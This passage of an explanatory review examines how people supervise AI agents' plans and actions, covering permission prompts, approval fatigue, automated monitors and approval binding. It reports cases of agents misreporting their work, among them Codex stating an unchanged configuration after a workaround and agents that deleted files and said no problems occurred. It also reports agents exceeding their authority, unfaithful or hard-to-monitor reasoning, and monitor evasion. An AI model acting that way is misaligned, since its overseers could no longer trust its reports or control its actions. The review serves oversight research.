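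In Fok and Weld's terms, a description of the process gives people little they can verify, but comparing the agent's method with their own sometimes helps them find errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, as the task required. A description of the process can therefore expose a missing step, but it is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. Several people felt lost with the list of requirements because it was disconnected from the order of events. They opened the full trace eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart.

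Some participants also accepted wrong answers because the interface showed evidence for them, even when they hadn't looked at all of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Participants may have treated the ticks the same way. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a tick.

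The Amsterdam plan would also look sensible in a flowchart, because a reader would have to notice that no step considers departure times.

### What finished answers cannot show about plans

The three studies tested whether people can judge a finished answer, not a plan. A participant who doubted a price could look it up, and in the third study many did part of the task themselves in the browser. A supervisor can't look up whether a plan will succeed, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. But a plan is otherwise easier to review, because it is shorter and the agent can't have misread numbers in steps it hasn't taken. The catch rate for plans could therefore be higher or lower than 54%.

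The researchers also chose questions with a right answer for the second and third studies, and asked participants to imagine that they had set the tasks. This made the judgements easy to score but left little room for disagreements about preferences. Even so, three participants in the third study disagreed with the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. This is encouraging for plan review, where the user could change an assumption before the agent acts on it, but it doesn't show how many people would notice one unwelcome assumption among ten acceptable ones.

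With 12 participants in each study, even fairly large effects would be hard to detect. For accuracy in the third study, the 95% confidence interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The participants also worked in technology, had used agents before, and knew their job was to look for errors. An ordinary user who wants a ticket booked would probably check less carefully.

### Making people think first

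If people accept explanations without thinking them through, an interface could make them think before they can approve an action. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. In a common version, the person commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't influence it.

Results for forcing designs are mixed. They have reduced overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have, according to a review of the research in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the review also cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which forcing designs reduced agreement with both wrong and correct predictions.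 This raises both *d* and *f*, the opposite of the harmful explanation's effect, and is worthwhile only if bad plans are common or harmful enough.

Committing first is also awkward for plans, because a user who has to write their own plan gains little from delegating. The Amsterdam user might write "08:00 train", which would lead to a discussion of the cancellation but wouldn't reveal the price ranking. Asking them how early they are willing to leave before showing any flights would help more. But someone has to know that this question matters, and the agent that ignored departure times probably wouldn't ask it.

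*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that people answer after seeing the plan. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

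People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no question. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question as more helpful, so choosing a design based on user ratings would have led to the wrong choice.

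Even the advantage of the assumptions question is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half of those in the group with no question. In the adjusted analysis, plans with errors also looked easier to judge than plans without them, which is the opposite of the raw results. One possible reason is that the analysis swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers, but the published results don't show whether it did. If the labels were swapped, the assumptions question made people more accurate than having no question, and otherwise it made them less accurate.

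Other designs show people the missing information instead of asking them to find it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw arguments both for and against an answer were the least likely to be wrong when they accepted it. In a pilot study on beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues similarly found that highlighting evidence for both possible answers led to less overreliance than highlighting evidence for only the recommended one. For a travel plan, these findings support showing the arguments for the 09:00 and 06:00 flights side by side.

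People often have to wait while an agent runs, and an interface could use that time. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made without being told to. The 16 participants used it while an agent built a web application or made a video. The chat helped them notice things they had left out of their instructions and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught.

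### The best case for explanations

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from an experiment on permission prompts by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026). *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with the raw invoice data.

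Eighty people each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four displays. The first was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of the consequence, here that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula, 6*d* − 8*f*, to their results:

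| Display | *d* | *f* | Median time | What review would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.45 | 0.08 | 16 seconds | 2.03 |
| Exact details | 0.57 | 0.10 | 23 seconds | 2.60 |
| Instruction and log | 0.68 | 0.13 | 39 seconds | 3.05 |
| Instruction and consequence | 0.76 | 0.14 | 33 seconds | 3.42 |

The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, while the false rejection rate rose by six points. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had no effect on approvals. It didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two displays.

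Evidence from real work also suggests that reviewers respond when an explanation doesn't match what it describes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. In 1.7% of them, the agent's description clearly didn't match the code, most often because it claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Reviewers accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest. Some reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, but agents that write misleading descriptions may also write worse code, which reviewers would reject anyway. The reviewers could also compare the description with finished code, which a person reviewing a plan can't do.

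The success of the permission prompts depended on several conditions, the first being a reliable source of information. The displays with a log used records of what the agent had done, not the agent's own account. An agent's stated reason for an action isn't backed by such records. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared approval requests with and without the agent's explanation, but its approvers were simulations and language models, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

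The records also have to be complete, and the system has to interpret them correctly. Participants saw only correct statements of the consequences, so the experiment didn't test how people react to wrong ones. In the researchers' tests, the monitor that would produce these statements in practice detected 89% of violations. A supervisor who had learned to rely on its statements might approve most of the violations it missed.

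Bad requests also have to be common or harmful enough to justify the extra false rejections. With gains of 10 and losses of 30, and if *d* and *f* stayed the same, the fourth display would beat the ordinary prompt only if more than about 6% of requests were bad. In the experiment, half were. If the loss were 300, which is plausible for leaked financial data, the threshold would fall below 1%. But people who rarely see a bad request may also pay less attention. The participants were unpaid volunteers who reviewed only 12 requests each, so their attention had little time to fade.

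Finally, the user must have said what they want. "Summary totals only" is a clear instruction that the interface can repeat beside the request, so the reviewer has to compare two statements. If the Amsterdam user had written "not before seven", the interface would show those words next to a 06:00 departure, and most people would presumably see the conflict. But the user never wrote that, so the interface would show only their request to reach Amsterdam by 14:00, which the 06:00 flight satisfies.

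## Whether the agent does what its plan says

Suppose the Amsterdam user notices the early start, asks for the 09:00 flight at 230 euros instead, and approves the revised plan. This approval protects the user only if the agent then does what the plan says. The agent may face choices that the plan doesn't mention, or depart from the plan when the booking site fails. A command may do more than its name suggests. And if the agent's stated reason for choosing a flight didn't produce the choice, correcting that reason may not improve its next plan.

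### Choices the plan leaves open

A plan to "book the 09:00 flight" sets the departure time but leaves the fare class and luggage open. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows how arbitrarily an agent can make such open choices. The study used customer-service and office tasks in which the agent could usefully read two records, A and B, in either order. The agent received a plan that put A first, the same plan with B first, or no plan.

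The agents mostly followed their plans. In the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read A first 91% of the time with the A-first plan, 85% without a plan, and less than 1% with the B-first plan. In a further test on 40 tasks, the researchers reversed the customer's account list, which had originally listed A first and B last. Without a plan, this cut the share of runs that went to A by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. When a plan specified the priority, the order of the list made almost no difference.

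These choices only affected what the agent read first, and the plans had no clear effect on how often it completed the retail and airline tasks. Still, if someone approves a vague plan, the outcome may depend on the order in which a website lists its fares. Supervisors should therefore make sure that the plan specifies any choice they care about.

### How closely agents follow longer plans

One stated priority is easier for an agent to follow than a ten-step plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow whole plans on four benchmarks. These cover simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing reported software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Three fairly small open-weight models each chose a kind of plan, wrote it out, and then worked one step at a time with the plan in view,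 but nothing forced them to follow it.

A rule-based program then compared the plan with the actions. It ignored any text that didn't call for an action, and counted a plan as followed only if it could match every remaining step to an action in the planned order. Extra actions in between didn't count against the agent. By this measure, the models followed 12% to 45% of their plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and 42% to 68% on WebArena. The rates also varied with the kind of plan (the ranges cover the different models):

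| Kind of plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential: the agent may revise the rest after each step | 31–49% | 51–70% | 21–23% |
| Predefined: the agent fixes all steps in advance | too few plans | 15–29% | 28–30% |
| Hierarchical: the agent splits the task into subgoals with their own steps | 1–11% | 15–23% | 15–17% |

Hierarchical plans did worst, but they were also the longest. On ALFWorld they averaged nine or ten steps, while sequential plans averaged four or five. Longer plans tend to score lower on an all-or-nothing measure because a single missed step counts as failure. An agent with an 85% chance of following each step would complete 44% of five-step plans but only 20% of ten-step plans. The actual drop on ALFWorld was steeper, from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for six or seven, and almost zero for longer plans.

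It's also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages are therefore rough, and stronger models may do better. But the percentages are low enough that a developer takes a considerable risk by reading only the plan and ignoring the agent's intermediate steps, as one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did.

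A plan that reads well is also weak evidence that the task will succeed. On ALFWorld, a language model rated each plan's quality without seeing what happened next, and its ratings barely correlated with success (at most 0.18).

### When the agent meets an obstacle

An agent is often right to depart from its plan. If the 09:00 flight sells out while the agent is filling in the form, it can't book that flight as planned. The replacement should still meet the conditions under which the user approved the original, and the user should find out about the change.

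*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The usual way of running the problems failed with a Windows permission error, so Codex switched to running them one after another. This worked, but the problems now shared one stream of random numbers, while each problem in the baseline had its own, so the comparison was no longer like for like. The user would not have found this out, because Codex mentioned the switch in its report but also wrote that the configuration and seed were the same.

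An obstacle can also lead an agent to exceed its authority. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but only on one test, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

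### Commands and their effects

An agent can carry out exactly the step that the user approved and still cause harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips and grips it so hard that it crushes the chips. The robot's plan to pick up the bag was fine but didn't specify how much force to use.

With software, the description itself can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described security attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses with no known victim. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an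 agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which the same symbol stands for. Failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218 reports and failures of user review to 105, with some reports in more than one group. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to their files.

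Some of these commands were long single-line scripts that few people could check at a glance. Others were short but just as uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file setup.py contains, so the supervisor sees the exact action without knowing its effect. This limits how much an interface can help by adding exact details to a prompt. Doing so helped in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where the details were a file and its recipient.

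An agent's own account of what it did is unreliable. In 68% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately said that no problems had occurred. Data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the outcome for the data was known.

These figures don't show how often agents damage files or how often prompts mislead people. Users rarely publicly report a prompt that helped them stop a mistake, and they are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file.

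### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

A plan usually comes with reasons, and a supervisor may approve it because the reasons sound right. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or its wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Each failure needs its own test. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, alter the reasoning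 and check whether the answer changes, or reword the reasoning and check whether performance drops. No leading developer publishes a full set of such tests.

Some of the clearest evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from experiments that give models hints. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Faithfulness seems to depend on the task. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model can keep writing long after it has settled on one. Choosing between two flights is easy for a current model, so it may well write its reason after it has already chosen.

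Stated reasons are still informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict how another model would behave, with and without its explanation. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best-performing models. But testing a model's explanation only once can mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation when given the same input again.

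The newest models don't show a uniform trend. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's evaluations consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, which is different from faithfulness. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall.

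An unfaithful reason matters most when a supervisor tries to correct the agent. Suppose the agent writes that it chose the 06:00 flight because it was the cheapest, but it actually took the first flight on a list the website had sorted by price. Both explanations fit the choice. If the supervisor rightly replies that price isn't everything, the agent may agree and still take the first flight on the next list, because it wasn't choosing by price.

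The user can protect themselves by relying on details they can check without trusting the agent's stated reason, such as the fare and the departure time. They can also treat the reason as a prediction and test it. If price decided the choice, the agent should choose the same flight when the list is reordered, and a different one when another flight is cheaper. One trial proves little because the agent's answers vary between runs. Few users would repeat the test for a single trip, but a developer could run it many times before release.

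### Finding the decisions that matter in a long run

When an agent works for hours, the user can't read everything it did. Sun and colleagues studied whether a language model acting as a monitor could find the decisions that a user should verify, and the evidence for them. They built three test sets with 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP removes several requirements from the document that describes a piece of software, while the code still implements them. The monitor has to find behaviour that the document no longer specifies. In one example, the missing rule is how to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of AI models.
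- SilentSwap leaves the document alone and changes five behaviours in the code, so that they no longer match it although the existing tests still pass. One change replaces a count of exact matches with a measure of similar meaning.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision that the user was about to object to, such as a cleanup step that would delete data the user wanted to keep.

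The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. A program that doesn't use a language model splits the record into pieces of evidence and notes where each came from. It then groups pieces that belong to the same activity. For example, a group from a session contains the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. The program links related groups and shows the monitor the ones relevant to the task, but the monitor still has to judge which decisions matter.

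The method improved most scores for most of the eight models tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages over the eight models were:

| Test set | Task | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision behind the objection | 0.42 | 0.47 |

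When given the original material, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42% of the longest. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions by 11 points.

False alarms remain a serious problem. Sun and colleagues also gave three monitors 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. If one session in five contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would produce about 11 useful alerts and 13 unnecessary ones per 100 sessions, and Luna would produce about 19 and 67. A user relying on Luna would therefore still have to check about 86 of every 100 sessions.

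Better organisation alone won't fix most of the remaining errors. The monitor had the relevant evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of its failures in the two code-based sets, and in all of its failures in FeedbackTrace. In those cases, it failed to identify that what the agent had done would matter to the user. The Amsterdam agent had the same problem with early starts, and a monitor that has no more information about the user than the agent does is likely to share it. These scores also don't measure whether people make better decisions after reading the monitors' alerts.

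### Making an approval hold

Software can compare the action the user approved with the one the agent is about to take. In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), the system records a payment's recipient and amount when the user approves it, then compares them with the request the browser sends. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, lets a reviewer approve a single use of one operation with exact arguments, and the system refuses any call that doesn't match. Approval can also wait until the agent has written its code. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the system scans that code for sensitive tools and pauses before they run, so the reviewer judges the actual calls rather than an earlier description of them.

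Binding an approval in this way guarantees only the details that the system compares. If the system compares only the recipient and the amount, an approval for a Tuesday ticket also covers a Wednesday ticket from the same airline at the same price. Nor does binding ensure that users understand what they approve. A user can approve the exact command "Run python3 setup.py" without knowing what the file will do. Exact binding also leads to more prompts. In *Agenra*, a failed attempt uses up its approval, so trying again requires a new one.

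When it is hard to tell from a command what it will do, it helps to show the user its effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command without asking permission, see which files changed, and undo any changes that look wrong. At the end, the user reviews a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user's final review could stop them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

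This works because a file system can hold back a change. It can't undo an agent reading a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. A file system also can't recall a sent email or a payment. For the Amsterdam ticket, the closest equivalent to holding back the purchase is a free cancellation period, if the airline offers one. The final list of changed files may also be long, and it doesn't explain why the changes matter.

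Another option is to have software give the agent its steps in the planned order. Oota and colleagues built programs that do this. With hierarchical plans, they raised one model's success rate on ALFWorld to 84%, compared with 48% when the model was only shown a plan. However, the agents completed only 30% to 41% of these plans in full before they reached their step limit. All three models also did worse on ALFWorld with a fixed plan than with one they could revise, but two of the three did better with the fixed plan on SWE-bench.

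If the agent may revise its plan, the user needs to know what has changed since they approved it. Sun and colleagues added a review to Codex for this purpose. Before Codex finishes, it compares what it did with the original plan and checks whether any change needs further tests, disclosure or the user's approval. In the experiment with the random numbers, this led Codex to discover the difference, restore the separate streams, run the comparison again and tell the user. The evidence is limited, since the researchers tried only five tasks, each once with the reviews and once without. Because the agent reviews its own work, it may also overlook the same problems again.

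Even with a list of changes, the system needs a way to decide which ones should stop the agent. One way is to attach conditions to the approval and ask again only when one of them fails. Suppose a user prefers the 09:00 flight to the 06:00 one at any fare below 260 euros, and the 09:00 fare rises from 230 to 236 euros at checkout. An approval for exactly 230 euros would trigger a new prompt, although the user would certainly say yes. An approval for "the 09:00 flight, up to 260 euros" would let the agent continue at 236 euros and make it ask at 270.

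The user has to state such a limit, and many people couldn't name a figure without seeing the alternatives. The system also has to detect when a condition fails. A program can easily compare a fare with a limit, but it takes judgement to detect that a workaround has changed the meaning of an experiment. The monitors that Sun and colleagues tested often detected evidence of such a change but didn't identify it as important.

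## How often people catch bad plans and bad actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent for everyday errands and asked whether they trusted its plans. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Three of the six tasks had a correct plan and three had a flawed one. The researchers separately varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action during the run, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

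### Trust in good and flawed plans

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues called this trust calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that deserved the top rating or distrusted one that didn't. The ranges below cover the four groups. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when nobody could edit the plan or step in.

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants with calibrated trust | Correct outcomes without involvement |
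|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights between London and Amsterdam | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

Participants mostly trusted every plan, which is why they seem to have judged the correct ones well. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of both the flawed plans and the correct ones. If distrusting a plan had meant rejecting it, *d* and *f* would both have been 0.13, and rejecting one plan in eight at random would have worked equally well.

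However, the last column shows that the credit card plan, which the researchers rated as flawed, led to the right outcome 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer test because it could not succeed as written. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but the plan read well in English, and at most 27% of any group distrusted it.

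The plan for Japan, by contrast, was correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A user could therefore be right to approve the plan and still get the wrong trip.

### Editing plans and stepping in

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, raising its average rating from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5 and its share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made all three correct plans worse. For the alarms, correct outcomes fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times, although the currency plan needed a split.

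The formula with *d* and *f* leaves out this kind of error because it only covers stopping a plan or letting it through unchanged. A supervisor who wrongly rejects a good plan loses its benefit, but one who wrongly edits it may turn it into a bad plan and believe they improved it.

Stepping in while the agent was working helped most with the trip to Japan, where participants could see which itinerary the agent had picked. Even there, the share of correct outcomes rose from 3–6% to only 22–23%. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right with no human involvement and 56% right when people could both edit the plan and correct the actions. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

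The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. Better agents make fewer of these mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and none of the errands were their own. The flaws were technical, so the study doesn't measure how often people miss a plan that conflicts with their preferences.

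### What rejection rates reveal

People who use agents for their own work reject plans far more often than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Five months earlier, in March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

It's tempting to conclude that users check plans carefully and wave commands through. But as with prompts, a rejection rate is not a catch rate, since nobody knows how many of the plans were bad. If *b* is the share of plans that conflict with what users want, then

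rejection rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The share of plans that users reject doesn't show how well they catch bad ones. If 40% of plans are bad, and users reject 90% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones, they reject 39% of all plans (0.36 + 0.03). Users who reject plans at random could have the same rejection rate, even if only 10% of plans are bad. Rejecting a plan can also mean different things. One user may refuse the whole approach, while another likes the plan but wants to change a file name.

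Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan of the files to change before the agent writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans and so rejected at most 18%, less than half the rate in Claude Code. HULA's plans may have been better, its users less critical, or its tasks easier.

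### A trial with planted commands

The simplest way to know which requests are bad is to plant bad ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had stopped.

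By these counts, a second check by a person would have added little. People stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the missed commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Together, auto mode and people would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison noted that auto mode would still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

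The human figure is uncertain for several reasons. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was introducing auto mode as the default when it published the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large to explain by small choices in the analysis, but an independent trial on people's own projects could produce a rather different human catch rate.

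The published results also omit false rejection rates. For people, the 3% rejection rate in real use is a rough estimate, since most of those prompts were presumably harmless. If *d* = 0.136, *f* = 0.03, 2% of requests are bad, and each bad request causes a loss of 30, the earlier formula gives 0.6*d* − 9.8*f* = −0.21. Human review would then do slightly more harm than good, even if it took no time. With a loss of 300, it would be worth about 0.52 per request before subtracting the time it takes. This calculation combines data from two different groups of people, so it is only a rough guide.

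Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the trial, but users who prefer manual approval may do different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

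Recognising a dangerous command is different from recognising a plan that conflicts with one person's wishes. A model can tell that wiping a disk is bad without knowing the user, because it's bad for almost anyone, but it has to know whether the user minds getting up early to judge a 06:00 flight. The trial therefore doesn't show that an automated reviewer would catch 89% of the plans a user would want to reject, or that the user would catch only 13.6% of them.

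### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more permission prompts. In Anthropic's trial, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue might not explain the whole human decline, because people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Randomly assigning in advance how many prompts each tester sees before the dangerous one would separate the two effects, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this.

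Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it isn't the main reason people missed these commands. Without any decline, the testers would have stopped about 17% of them instead of 13.6%. They may have approved the rest out of a habit learned in their everyday work, or because they didn't understand what the commands would do.

A study of finished code suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

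Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The 1-of-11 result comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment, silent defects were no easier to catch after a visible failure than before one. Still, the pattern is worrying for people who supervise an agent that is almost always right, because they see few failures to keep them alert.

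Participants didn't notice that they were missing defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

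After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but seeing their own misses may also have helped. Supervisors rarely get this kind of feedback, since a person who approves a harmful command may find out much later or never.

An organisation could provide this feedback by planting known errors among real requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A missed error could lead to a break, retraining or a change of reviewer. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. They acknowledge that both are workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. The catch rate for planted errors may also be higher than the true rate, since reviewers who expect a test are likely to read more carefully.

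### Why catch rates differ so much

People did much better in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), everyday users who decided on each action separately refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. The table compares this with the other measurements. For the study by He and colleagues, it counts distrusting a plan as rejecting it.

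| Study | What people judged | Share that was bad | *d* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Plans they could not edit | Half | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One planted per session | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks | Half | 0.39 | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ordinary permission prompts | Half | 0.45 | 0.08 |
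| Yan | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The share of bad requests probably explains some of the difference. Someone who sees a doubtful request every minute or two has a reason to read the next one, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions and had nothing else to do, whereas each prompt interrupted the testers' programming.

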